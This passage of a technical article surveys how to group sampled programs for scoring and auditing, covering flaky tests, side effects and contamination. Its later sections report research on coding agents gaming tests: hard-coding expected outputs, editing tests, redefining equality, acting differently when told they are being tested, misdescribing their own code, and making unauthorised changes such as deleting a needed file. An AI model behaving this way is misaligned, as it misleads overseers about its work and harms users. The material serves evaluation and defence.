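| A and C | 50 and 70 | 0.004 | yes |

Program B would be grouped with both A and C, but A and C wouldn't be grouped with each other, so the relation doesn't divide the programs into classes. Linking programs in chains, as f1x does, would merge all three, and a long enough chain could connect a program that never passes to one that always does. The test also misses large differences when there are few runs. With five runs per program, it can't distinguish a program that passes all five from one that passes two.

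An evaluator could instead sort programs into fixed bands by their own pass rates, such as 90% to 100%. Each program then belongs to exactly one class, although a program near a boundary may land on either side by chance. An evaluator who only wants a score can average the pass rates without forming classes.

### How often verdicts change

Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, re-ran 1,929 archived evaluations of patches on SWE-bench Verified, each three times with four processor cores and three times with a quarter of a core. Only two evaluations, both from one task, gave inconsistent verdicts.

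Another 23 (1.2%) gave a consistent verdict that differed from the archived one. Nine of these involved tests that fetch a web page, which the isolated containers couldn't reach, and seven followed a change to the list of required tests. The remaining seven had no identified cause and didn't recur on a second machine. Rebuilding the containers changed 16 verdicts. Repeating a run in one environment can therefore make a verdict look more stable than it is.

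*Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) checked two collections of training tasks, SWE-Gym and SWE-rebench, for results that vary between runs. It ran each task's reference solution three times, changing the random seed and test order each time, and discarded the task if any verdict changed. This removed 6.8% of the tasks from SWE-Gym and 9.4% from SWE-rebench. In SWE-Gym, the main causes were the order of elements in sets, hash values and time zones. These rates are higher than those in the study by Ding and colleagues, probably because this check deliberately varied the conditions.

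Models also write flaky tests. In *On the Flakiness of LLM-Generated Tests*, Berndt, Bach and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and a Mistral model extend the test suites of four databases, then ran every test 30 times. Between 0% and 0.71% of the passing new tests were flaky, depending on model and database. Of the 115 flaky tests, 72 relied on an order that the database didn't guarantee.

Berndt and colleagues also added a coin flip to existing tests before showing them to the models. The models copied it into about two thirds of the new tests for SAP HANA, a commercial database, and half of those for MySQL.

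Both models date from 2024, but tests written by coding agents carry similar risks. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) found calls with unpredictable results in 5.2% of agent-written tests and 3.1% of human-written ones. These calls indicate a risk of failure, but many of the tests may never fail.

Reading the code is a poor way to tell whether a program will give different results on different runs. *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (2026) found that models which classify tests by their code did no better than always guessing the most common label. For 58% of 86 flaky tests, even manual inspection of the code and logs didn't reveal a cause.

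Resource limits matter more when an agent works inside the test environment. Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six different resource settings. Infrastructure errors caused 5.8% of tasks to fail under the strictest limits, compared with 0.5% without limits. The score was six percentage points higher without limits, partly because agents used the extra memory for approaches that would otherwise have failed.

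### Fixing seeds and clocks

Setting a fixed seed takes almost no computing time, although a program may use several random generators that each need their own seed. Python also has a setting that fixes the hash order. With it, `most_common` either always passes the tea-and-milk test or always fails it, depending on the value chosen, so the evaluator no longer sees that its results can vary.

Using one seed for every program can also make the score noisy again. Fifty copies of a program with the same seed all pass or all fail, just as they do in a shared run. Repeating the evaluation with that seed gives the same score, which hides the noise without reducing it. Running every program with the same ten seeds would reveal the noise but take ten times as many runs.

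Equivalent programs can end up in different classes even when the random seed is fixed. For example, two correct shuffles may use the same random numbers differently and return different orders.

Fixing the clock has similar drawbacks. It hides the bug in a program that fails only on 29 February, and a program that waits for the next second may never finish.

### Deterministic containers

An ordinary container fixes the files and installed packages but not the clock or the order in which threads run. *Reproducibility of Machine Learning* (2023) describes DetTrace, a container system that also controls these, so the result depends only on the files present at the start. DetTrace needs no changes to the program, but slows it down by an amount that depends on the task. *Efficient System-Enforced Deterministic Parallelism* (2010) describes an experimental operating system with the same kind of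 control, which is efficient at least for programs whose threads do a lot of work between exchanges.

Because a deterministic container makes threads take turns in the same way on every run, it will probably never expose a fault that loses an update in one ordering out of a thousand. Engineers looking for such faults add randomness instead. At Uber, *FlakyGuard* (2025) ran each flaky test 1,000 times to catch a failure and used a tool that varies the order of threads.

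### Recording and replaying

An evaluator can record what a program receives from outside and play it back in later runs. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* records web requests and their replies while the reference solution runs. In later runs, it returns the recorded reply if a request matches a recorded one in address, type and content. Otherwise, it reports an error and excludes the task.

Recording a program's entire execution is less useful for comparing samples. *Literate Tracing* (2025) notes that such recordings are often large and generally stop working once the code changes, so a recording of one sample can't replace a run of another.

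Replay can also reject correct programs that need something the reference solution didn't. Ding and colleagues tested a related method, which stores the packages that the reference solution uses and cuts off the network. The reference solutions passed on all 11 tasks, but six of 15 previously accepted patches failed. All six passed once Ding and colleagues added the missing packages. Grouping by verdict would have put these six patches in a class with wrong ones. The failure rate isn't typical, because Ding and colleagues chose tasks where this problem was likely.

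### Running programs more than once

Running a program repeatedly needs no special tools, but each run adds computing time. If a program fails 10% of the time, three runs have only a 27% chance of including both a pass and a failure, while 30 runs have a 96% chance. *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software* (2025) points out that even 10,000 runs can miss rare cases.

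Taking a majority vote over the runs hides the problem again. A program that passes 90% of the time will pass at least two of three runs 97% of the time, so the evaluator would record it as reliable. Reporting the pass rate avoids this.

An evaluator can partly check whether time-limit verdicts are stable without running the programs again. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) suggests adding 5 to 50 milliseconds to the recorded running times and seeing which verdicts change. The evaluator could then repeat only those runs. *s2n-bignum-bench* (2026), a benchmark of computer-checked proofs, instead timed its reference proofs three times before setting a limit for each problem.

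In the shortest-route example, an evaluator could run the ten quick tests three times on each program, using a new process and a new seed each time. The evaluator can then group the programs whose outputs never change into classes and run the full suite on each of the others separately. For the 60 good programs, the two extra rounds take 1,200 runs, or two minutes at a tenth of a second each, on top of the original 21 minutes for grouping. If a program gives an unusual output 10% of the time on every quick test, this check has about a 96% chance of detecting the variation. If it does so on only one of the tests, the chance is 27%.

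## Programs that change files, data or other state

An output signature records only what a program returns or prints, so it misses anything else that the program changes. These two functions sort a list:

```python
def p(xs):
    return sorted(xs)

def q(xs):
    xs.sort()
    return xs
```

`p` and `q` both return [1, 2, 3] for [3, 1, 2], and their outputs match on every other list of numbers. But `p` builds a new list, while `q` reorders the list that the caller passed in. Suppose a program stores a runner's lap times as [61, 58, 60], calls one of these functions to find the fastest lap, and then reads the first item of its own list to report the first lap. It reports 61 seconds if it called `p` and 58 if it called `q`.

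An evaluator can tell the two functions apart by comparing the caller's list before and after the call, unless the list was already sorted. For example, `q` leaves [1, 2, 3] unchanged, but it still returns the caller's own list instead of a copy, so any later change to the result would also change the original.

Programs can differ in the same way in their effects on files, databases and other computers:

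| Place | What both programs return | What only one of them does |
|---|---|---|
| File | The number of rows in a table | Saves the table again without its header |
| Database | "Order cancelled" | Cancels the customer's other orders as well |
| Network | "Message sent" | Sends the message twice |

Grouping such programs by output is a merging error if the difference between them matters to the evaluator. It matters to an auditor, who might read `p` and approve `q` along with it. If every test checks only the return value, `p` and `q` get the same verdicts, so the difference doesn't affect pass@k.

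*Task Success Is Not Enough*, a 2026 benchmark, measures how often AI agents make changes that the user hasn't authorised. Eleven models each carried out 201 tasks with email, calendars and support tickets. In one kind of task, the user asks for a reply to a customer's email about an outage, and an agent oversteps if it also comments on the internal ticket. Of the runs that met the user's goal, 12.8% included an unauthorised change. The figure falls to 4.1% without ambiguous requests, for which the agent should have asked a question and the benchmark counts the goal as met whatever the agent does. Grouping runs by whether they met the goal would put those with unauthorised changes in the same class as those without.

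### When one program changes the next one's result

Side effects can also cause contamination, where one program changes the result of a later one. The faulty function `c` from the earlier sorting example returns [2, 1, 2] for [2, 2, 1] and fails. Suppose the evaluator creates the input list [2, 2, 1] once and passes it to every function. If `q` runs first, it changes the list to [1, 2, 2]. Function `c` then has nothing to swap, returns the right answer and passes.

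| Run order | Verdict on `c` | Verdict on `q` |
|---|---|---|
| `c`, then `q` | fail | pass |
| `q`, then `c` | pass | pass |

Two exact copies of `c`, one running before `q` and one after it, would end up in different classes. Repeating the evaluation in the same order gives the same verdicts every time, unlike with a flaky test, so the evaluator has to change the order to notice this. Giving each function its own copy of the list prevents the problem.

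Contamination has affected repair tools. Java programs run inside a virtual machine that takes time to start, so some tools test many patches in one machine without restarting it. Chen and Zhang (2020) showed in *Fast and Precise On-the-fly Patch Validation for All* that this can produce wrong verdicts, because a patch may change a global variable that a later patch reads. Their tool, UniAPR, restores the original code and resets the virtual machine's global state after each patch. In their experiments, it gave no wrong verdicts and was still more than ten times as fast as restarting the machine for each patch.

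Restarting everything is safer but can take much longer than running the tests. Xiao and colleagues measured how long it took to test the patches that Recoder generates. The average per bug was almost 20 hours with the standard scripts of Defects4J, a collection of Java bugs, and 77 minutes with UniAPR, which reuses the virtual machine. That reuse may not account for all of the difference.

A test can even interfere with its own next run. In *Not All Correct Fixes Run Alike*, Peng, Hu and colleagues (2026) had to drop 87 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and the newer SWE-bench-Live whose tests couldn't be run many times in one process. Some of these tests left behind database rows, files or server threads that made a later run fail, in some cases only after enough had accumulated. A few others failed when run alone because they relied on something an earlier test in the same file had set up.

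### How the repair tools handled side effects

f1x avoids these problems because it evaluates only expressions without side effects. Patches in a value-based class share the rest of their code and give it the same values, so they write the same files and send the same messages, whether or not a test checks them. Mechtaev and colleagues also let f1x replace a call to one function with a call to another, but it tests those patches individually. There are relatively few of them.

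To use this approach on free-form samples, an evaluator would have to ensure that the whole program has no side effects. This is feasible if the task requires only a return value. The evaluator can start a new process for each sample, copy its arguments, make the file system read-only and block the network. A sample that tries to write a file or send a message will then get an error, and the evaluator can look at it separately.

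AE allows side effects but lists what each statement reads and writes, which Weimer and colleagues call its effect set. Suppose a program contains the first three statements in this table, and AE considers inserting the fourth somewhere among them:

| Statement | Reads | Writes |
|---|---|---|
| `x = 1;` | nothing | `x` |
| `save("a.txt", x);` | `x` | `a.txt` |
| `y = 2;` | nothing | `y` |
| `remove("a.txt");` | nothing | `a.txt` |

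The inserted statement shares nothing with `x = 1;` or `y = 2;`, so it can move past either without changing the result. It can't move past `save`, because both write to the same file. The four possible places therefore form two classes. The file exists at the end only if the program removes it before saving it.

Comparing effect sets doesn't show that two independently written programs are equivalent, since they could write different text to the same file. But the sets can help prevent contamination. If sample A writes nothing that sample B reads or writes, running A first can't change B's result. An evaluator could therefore record what each sample writes and restore only that before the next run. The recording would have to happen while the sample runs, because these effects are hard to work out from the code. For example, a Python program can build a file name as it runs.

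When AccMut forks a process, the operating system separates the mutants' memory but not their files, so two mutants that write to the same file could overwrite each other's data. Wang and colleagues solved this by replacing the C library's functions for file access. The replacements divide each file into pages and keep a table for each process that shows where its pages are. If one mutant writes to a shared page, AccMut copies that page to a new file and changes only that mutant's table, so the other mutants continue to read the original page.

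Replacing library functions isn't enough for free-form samples, which may start other programs or access files without calling those functions, so the copying has to happen in the operating system. Containers often use a layered file system for this, in which every run starts from the same read-only files and stores its changes in a separate layer. Deleting that layer restores the starting state. The layer also shows which files the run added, changed or deleted, so the evaluator can use it as part of a signature.

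Databases and network services need separate handling. An evaluator can restore a database from a saved copy before each run and replace an email server with a fake one that records messages without sending them.

### Recording the final state

Agent benchmarks already score agents by the effects of their actions. In τ-bench, an agent talks to a simulated user and can change a database. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) explains that the agent passes if the final state is equivalent to the one produced by a reference sequence of actions. *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (2026) compares states instead of actions because different sequences can correctly meet the same request.

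*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) applies this to 507 business tasks, such as handling a return for an online shop. Its evaluator compares the final database with the expected one field by field, so it finds duplicate records and changes to unrelated objects. In 30 tasks, it also checks the agent's reply, because the database doesn't record what the agent told the customer. *STAGE-Claw* (2026) covers a whole working environment, including files, a browser, email and a calendar. It accepts any of a set of final states if the agent has preserved the relevant existing data.

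For grouping, nobody has to specify the right final state. The evaluator can start every sample from the same state and compare the results with each other, as with output signatures. A wider signature could include:

| What to record | What it can reveal | What can split equivalent programs |
|---|---|---|
| Exit code | A crash after printing the right answer | Different codes for the same error |
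| Arguments after the call | A reordered list | Changes that the caller never sees |
| Final files | A deleted or overwritten file | Timestamps and random file names |
| Final database | Duplicate or unrelated changes | Automatically assigned record numbers |
| Outgoing requests | A message sent twice | Random request numbers |
| System calls | A file created and later deleted | Reading a file in larger blocks |

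Outgoing requests are especially important when a program can't tell whether an action worked. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) tests how agents handle this by sometimes giving them an inconclusive reply, whether or not the change happened. A program that repeats a payment after such a reply may charge the customer twice and still print "paid".

Checking only the final state can also miss what a program did earlier. A program could copy a customer's data to a temporary file, upload it and delete the file, leaving no trace on the disk. *Task Success Is Not Enough* therefore checks a log of every successful change as well as the final state. For each change, the log records the tool, the action, the object, the fields and whether anyone outside the organisation can see it. The log leaves out reads, failed attempts and actions that changed nothing, because including them would make equivalent runs look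 different.

### More detail means smaller classes

Adding something to a signature can split classes but never merge them, so every addition reduces the possible saving. In the shortest-route example, the 120 distinct programs form 15 classes by output. Suppose that adding the final files splits them into 24 classes, and adding system calls splits them into 108. The break-even condition from that example then gives the most that grouping can cost per program before it stops saving anything:

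| Signature | Classes | Limit, out of 50 test runs |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 15 | 43.75 runs |
| Outputs and final files | 24 | 40 runs |
| Outputs, final files and system calls | 108 | 5 runs |

Grouping takes ten quick test runs per program, so with system calls in the signature, it would use more runs than it saves. A reviewer would also have to read 108 programs instead of 15. Recording takes time too, which is why ExpressAPR compares patches only when they can change few memory locations.

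Many of the recorded effects may come from the test rather than the program. Peng and colleagues recorded the system calls made during a single run of each test to find tests that access files or the network, and they excluded 206 of the 545 tasks that remained at that stage. In projects such as Django, the code under test was often a pure calculation, but the test around it created temporary files or filled a database.

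An auditor can use detailed records without splitting classes. If 60 programs give the same outputs, but 59 write one file and the other deletes a folder, the auditor can keep all 60 in one class and also read the one that deletes the folder. This adds one program to the reading list, while grouping programs by exact system calls might add dozens.

### Running time and memory

Programs with the same outputs and final state can still differ in speed. Peng and colleagues studied 262 tasks with at least two different correct patches, written by four current models or by the project's developers. They ran the test that had exposed the bug and measured its running time and the number of processor instructions, which is less sensitive to whatever else the computer is doing.

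The patches differed significantly in instruction count for 110 tasks (42%) and in time for 91 (35%). Most differences were tiny, and in the median task the standard deviation between patches was 0.21% of the average instruction count and 0.59% of the average time. At the 5% significance level, about 13 of the 262 tasks would appear to differ by chance even if no patches did. These tests check correctness and may use small inputs, so the same patches could differ more on larger ones.

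A few differences were much larger. In the astronomy library Astropy, a function that compares version numbers crashed on versions such as "0.12dev". The developers had recently stopped using a slow package for these comparisons, and their fix kept it out. DeepSeek V4 Pro used the same approach, while the other three models brought the package back:

| Patch from | How it compares versions | Instructions (billions) | Time (seconds) |
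|---|---|---|---|
| Developers, DeepSeek | Fast method only | 48.8 | 3.97 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Fast method, slow package after an error | 64.9 | 5.49 |
| GPT 5.6, Qwen 3.8 Max | Slow package only | 103.4 | 9.15 |

All of these patches pass the test, so an auditor who groups them by verdict might read only the developers' version and miss that other patches had restored the package.

Measuring such small differences takes far more work than grouping could save. Peng and colleagues used five separate processes per patch, each of which ran the test about 16,000 times in the median task, for a total of about 80,000 runs per patch. For most purposes, an evaluator only needs to detect large differences, which takes a few runs on inputs of different sizes. If doubling the length of a list roughly doubles one program's running time and quadruples another's, the second is likely to exceed a time limit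 first.

Peng and colleagues didn't compare memory use, but it can matter just as much. One program may read a file line by line and another may load it all at once, yet both give the same output on a small test. Under a 4 GB memory limit, only the second would fail on a 10 GB file. The operating system can report each process's peak memory use, so an evaluator can collect it during the quick tests.

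For tests with a time or memory limit, the evaluator could first run the class member that needed the most time or memory on the largest quick input. If it passes, the others probably will too, though a program that is fast on small inputs may be slow on large ones. If it fails, the evaluator should test the other members individually, because they may stay within the limit.

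## Programs written to pass the tests

Suppose an evaluator tests a sorting function on [3, 1, 2] and [2, 2, 1]. A program could store the right answers for these two lists and return every other list unchanged. It would pass both tests and be in the same class as correct programs, whether the evaluator groups by output or by verdict. Adding inputs will probably separate two programs that match by accident, but it doesn't help with a program whose author has seen the new inputs too.

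This happens if the program's text depends on the tests, even if the code model didn't plan anything. For example, the model could have read the tests while it worked, or its training could have rewarded programs that passed similar tests.

### What the bound assumes

Ravuri and Amarasinghe argue that a few hundred tests suffice, using the formula (1 − δ)^m, where δ is the share of inputs on which two programs differ. They assume that the inputs are random with respect to the program and that nobody has deliberately made the difference rare.

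The first assumption fails when a program's author has the exact test inputs. The function with two stored answers is wrong on almost every unsorted list, so δ is large and a few random lists would expose it. But the evaluator's two lists aren't random with respect to this program, so the formula doesn't apply to them.

An author who knows only how the evaluator draws inputs can break the second assumption by making δ tiny. If δ is one in a billion, the chance that 1,000 random inputs miss the difference is

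> (1 − 10⁻⁹)^1000 ≈ 0.999999

If a program misbehaves on one input in a billion (δ = 10⁻⁹), an evaluation that draws a thousand inputs has about a one-in-a-million chance of revealing the fault. Raising that chance to 95% takes about three billion inputs. Running them takes 50 minutes per program at a microsecond per run, and more than nine years at a tenth of a second. The program's author can make δ even smaller. A program that misbehaves on a single 64-bit number has a δ of about 5 × 10⁻²⁰. If the evaluator draws only short lists, a program that fails only on long ones has a δ of zero, and no number of inputs will reveal the fault.

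### What this costs an auditor

Take a class of 100 programs, one of which misbehaves on inputs outside the tests. An auditor who reads one member at random finds this deviant program 1% of the time, and an auditor who reads ten finds it 10% of the time, assuming they recognise the fault when they see it. With d deviant programs in a class of s, the chance of finding at least one by reading r members is

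> 1 − C(s − d, r) / C(s, r)

This is the pass@k formula with deviant programs in place of passing ones. For a class of 100 it gives:

| Deviant programs | Read 1 | Read 10 | Read 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 45% |
| 5 | 5% | 42% | 95% |
| 30 | 30% | 98% | almost 100% |

Grouping can even make an audit weaker. In the earlier audit example, 200 samples fall into 18 classes. Six have 90, 40, 25, 15, 10 and 8 members, and the other twelve have one each. An auditor who reads one random member of each class reads 18 programs. If the auditor instead read 18 of the 200 at random, they would have a 9% chance of finding any particular program.

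| Where the deviant program is | One random member per class | 18 random samples |
|---|---|---|
| Class of 90 | 1.1% | 9% |
| Class of 15 | 6.7% | 9% |
| Class of 8 | 12.5% | 9% |
| Its own class | 100% | 9% |

Grouping does better only if the deviant program's class has fewer than 200/18 (about eleven) members. If the deviant program is equally likely to be any of the 200, the two methods are equally good on average. The deviant program is in a given class of s members with probability s/200, and reading one member of that class then finds it with probability 1/s, so each of the 18 classes contributes 1/200, for a total of 18/200.

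Grouping helps an auditor only if faulty programs end up in small classes more often than they would by chance. Programs with accidental faults often do, because an input that reveals the fault also separates the program from the others. A faulty program that matches the correct ones on every test ends up in their class, which may be the largest. It doesn't add a single-member class, so it doesn't raise the Good–Turing estimate of unseen behaviour.

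An auditor can reduce this risk by also reading some programs at random. An auditor who reads the 18 representatives and another 18 randomly chosen programs will find a deviant program in the class of 90 about 11% of the time, and will still find every program that is alone in its class. The representatives should also be chosen at random, because if the auditor always reads the shortest program in a class, an author can avoid attention by writing a longer one.

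### How often models special-case tests

Researchers speak of reward hacking when a system gets a high score without doing the intended task. Writing code that recognises particular tests, known as special-casing, is one form of it. An ordinary benchmark counts a special-cased pass as a success, so Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, made tasks that no honest program can pass. They started from LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench Verified and changed the tests in one of two ways:

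- The one-off version changes the expected output of one test. A test for prime numbers might then require 7 not to be prime.
- The conflicting version adds a copy of an existing test with a different expected output, so the two contradict each other.

The prompt tells the model to follow the task description and to stop and explain if a test contradicts it. Any pass therefore means that the model broke the instructions. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5 depended heavily on the conditions:

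| Tasks | Condition | Impossible tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench, one-off | Strict prompt | 2.9% |
| LiveCodeBench, conflicting | Loose prompt | 92% |
| LiveCodeBench, conflicting | Strict prompt | 1% |
| SWE-bench, one-off | Strict prompt | 76% |
| SWE-bench, conflicting | Loose prompt | 66% |
| SWE-bench, conflicting | Strict prompt | 54% |
| SWE-bench, conflicting | Strict prompt, option to hand over to a human | 9% |

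Special-casing accounts for only some of these passes. Models also edited the tests, recorded earlier calls so that the same input could give a different result the second time, or redefined equality between values. On the one-off SWE-bench tasks, OpenAI's models mostly special-cased the tests, while the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited them. If an evaluator runs a clean copy of the tests, the edits have no effect, but the other three methods still work.

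Redefined equality can also corrupt the grouping. If a program returns an object defined to equal everything, a naive comparison will match its output with any other. The evaluator should accept only plain values, such as numbers and text, and compare them outside the program's process.

Models game the tests much less often when an honest solution exists. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave three coding agents 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems and let them read and edit the test files. For nine of the problems, the tests rejected some valid answers or contradicted the problem description.

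| Agent | Hard-coded tests, 145 sound problems | Hard-coded tests, nine flawed problems |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5 | 0.7% | 44% |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.1% | 33% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 22% |

There are only nine flawed problems, so the figures in the last column represent four, three and two programs. A hard-coded answer may be the only way to pass those problems, so an evaluator who finds special-casing should also check the test.

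Gabor and colleagues separately counted heuristic solutions, which are less clearly cheating. Claude Code wrote one in 21% of its attempts at the sound problems. For example, a program might solve small inputs properly but print 0 for large ones because 0 is usually right. Such a program is wrong on inputs that the tests may not contain.

Larger tasks leave more room for programs to pass tests without working properly. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had agents build 30 complete systems, from a JSON parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of single features, but the tests that combined those features were hidden. For one task, a compiler, Codex wrote a program that recognised the visible test programs and returned stored outputs. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

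An earlier version from the same run was a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure discarded it because the other version scored higher on the visible tests. Drawing many samples and keeping the one that scores best on known tests can therefore favour special-casing even when few samples do it. But Zhao and colleagues found that such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, a program's features worked separately but not together, as in a database that passed all its visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones.

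Developers' system cards contain similar measurements. Gabor and colleagues cite Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which Sonnet 4 failed hidden tests on 5% of coding tasks prone to reward hacking and Sonnet 4.5 on 1%. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model hacked 37.5% of impossible coding problems without special instructions and 20.0% when prompted not to hack. Claude Opus 4.6 hacked 45.0% and 37.5%, respectively.

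The newest results come from a December 2026 test by the AI safety company Gray Swan, which Faisal (2026) reports on in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. Across 25 scenarios in 11 environments, GPT-6.2 Astra hacked 0.8% of the time and Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. The test covers more than code written to pass tests. In one scenario, an agent frees disk space by deleting a file that another team still needs.

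A hacking rate from one benchmark may not apply elsewhere. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested models on 21 games with planted loopholes and concluded that a model's tendency to hack in one setting doesn't predict its behaviour in another. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) extends the approach to 89 coding environments. Because the loopholes are planted, their use can be detected automatically.

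Prompts are also less dependable than the drop from 92% to 1% suggests. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces a 2025 experiment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Adding "Please do not cheat" left the rate of reward hacking at 80%, and asking the model to use methods the task's designer probably intended raised it to 95%.

Newer models may also behave differently when they know they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that its author calls tentative. When a line was added saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. An evaluator who finds little special-casing in an obvious test therefore can't assume that the rate is as low in ordinary use.

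### New inputs and hidden tests

The simplest defence is to draw the inputs after the samples are finished. A program that relies on stored answers can't have them for lists that didn't exist when the model wrote it, so it will probably fail on the first few. The evaluator has to keep the random seed secret until the samples are finished, because anyone with the seed and the generator can produce the inputs in advance.

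In the sorting example, new inputs would separate the functions with stored answers from the correct programs and put them in their own class, and the auditor could read one of them. But new inputs restore only the first assumption of the bound. An author who can guess what kind of inputs the evaluator will draw can still make δ very small.

Hiding fixed tests has a similar effect. In *ImpossibleBench*, hiding the tests reduced passes on the impossible SWE-bench tasks to almost zero. It also lowered scores on the original tasks, where the agents could no longer use the tests to check honest work. Read-only tests avoided that loss but still let agents special-case them.

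An evaluator can keep both benefits by showing the model some tests and hiding others. Programs that pass every visible test but fail a hidden one are worth inspecting. Gabor and colleagues found 14 such programs. Seven involved reward hacking, three were heuristic solutions, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed a special case.

How the tests are split affects what the hidden ones can catch. Gabor and colleagues hid a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, so the hidden tests had the same gaps as the visible ones. Three of Claude Code's heuristic solutions passed every hidden test. Hidden tests that combine features, as in *SpecBench*, can reveal more, but Zhao and colleagues warn that even a small difference between the visible and hidden test scores doesn't prove a program correct.

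Making these harder tests visible isn't a reliable alternative. When Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to the visible set, the gap for the database fell from 35 percentage points to 9, but the gap for the C compiler grew by 25 points.

Hidden tests must also be kept out of the agent's reach. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, reported in 2026 that one agent had found a web page with a benchmark's hidden tests and reference patch, and that another had obtained hidden test files and hard-coded the error message they checked for. Rogero also cites Cursor's analysis of 731 sessions in which Claude Opus 4.8 worked on SWE-bench Pro. A model reviewed the sessions and classified 63% of the successful solutions as having come from looking up a known fix.

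A copied fix may work on every input. If it does, it belongs in the same class as solutions the model worked out itself, and an auditor who reads it will find nothing wrong. The auditor would need the session record to see that the model copied the fix and that the score therefore overstates its ability.

### Comparing source code within a class

A program that behaves differently must contain code that causes the difference, so an auditor can compare the text of programs within a class even though their outputs match. This works best for patches to the same codebase, where most of the text is identical. Independently written programs can differ in every line for harmless reasons.

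Auditors can measure how similar each program is to its nearest neighbour and read the outliers. In the class of 100, reading the ten most unusual programs finds the deviant one 10% of the time if the ranking is no better than chance, so the ranking helps only if it beats that rate. Auditors should look for unusually short programs as well as unusually long ones, since the fake compiler had 2,900 lines and the real one had 7,900.

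This ranking fails if special-casing is common. If 60 of the 100 programs contain similar code for recognising tests, the programs without such code are the outliers. The auditor should then also read a few typical programs, which will almost certainly include a special-cased one.

An evaluator can also search each program for long strings or unusual numbers from the tests. This takes almost no time but is easy to defeat. The fake compiler, for example, stored only hashes of its test inputs, so a search for the inputs themselves would have found nothing.

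A more general check is to record which lines run during the tests and read the ones that never do. Suppose each of the 100 programs has 50 lines, three of which never run. The auditor then reads 300 lines instead of 5,000. Many of those lines will be harmless error handling, but they will also include any branch that runs only on a rare input the tests don't include. The check misses special-casing code that ran during the tests, and faults inside a calculation that runs every time.

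Language models can do a first check of every program. On the sound problems in *EvilGenie*, GPT-5 was given only the problem and the final code. It wrongly flagged one program and missed no known case of reward hacking, although the whole set contained only 12 cases. Zhong and colleagues used two Claude models to look for cheating in agents' sessions. The models detected 86% to 89% of it on LiveCodeBench but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench.

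Suppose a reader detects 60% of special-cased patches and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones (the 5% is illustrative). In a class with 99 honest patches and one special-cased patch, it flags about six. An auditor who reads the flagged patches finds the special-cased one 60% of the time, compared with 6% for an auditor who reads six patches chosen at random.

*hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* describes a system of this kind for GSO, a benchmark in which models make code faster. GPT-5 examines patches that have passed the correctness tests, and a majority vote determines the verdict. Voting reduces random errors, but not errors that every vote shares. In one case from *ImpossibleBench*, an agent's patch gave priority to outdated settings that the task had asked it to replace, and the reviewing model accepted the agent's explanation that this was backward compatibility.

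It may therefore help to remove comments and explanations before the review, so that auditors check what the program does before reading what the model wrote about it. In peralice's experiment, Fable 5.2 described its solutions with numbers slightly different from those in its code, which at first made correct cheating verdicts look like grader mistakes.

### Which relations survive an adversary

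Two programs with identical text will do the same thing if they start in identical isolated environments. The environment includes the input, files, clock, random seed and order of threads. This holds whatever the author writes, because nothing distinguishes the two copies when they run. Reading one copy also covers the rest, including their behaviour on untested inputs.

Most of the other relations give weaker assurance:

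| Relation | Does it hold against an adversary? |
|---|---|
| Identical text, identical isolated environment | Yes |
| Identical compiled code, identical isolated environment | Yes |
| Identical text after removing comments and renaming variables | Only if the program can't read its own text or variable names |
| f1x's value-based classes | Yes, but only for the test that produced them |
| Equal output signatures | No |
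| Equal verdict vectors | No |
| A language model's judgment that two programs are equivalent | No |

The third relation was exact in the shortest-route example, where it found 80 duplicates among 200 samples. But a Python program can open its own source file or look up a variable by name, so two programs that differ only in a comment could behave differently. An evaluator who doesn't trust the author should reject programs that do either, or compare the original text.

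f1x's classes hold whatever the author intends, because the tool writes the candidate expressions itself and checks every value during the run. But each class covers only one test, so an auditor can't approve one patch after reading another.

A proof of functional equivalence would also remain reliable, provided that it covers every input and everything else the programs can read. Without such a proof, the auditor in the shortest-route example can't rely on the 15 classes formed by output. If none of the 80 duplicates can read its own text, the auditor can still safely skip them and read only the other 120 programs.
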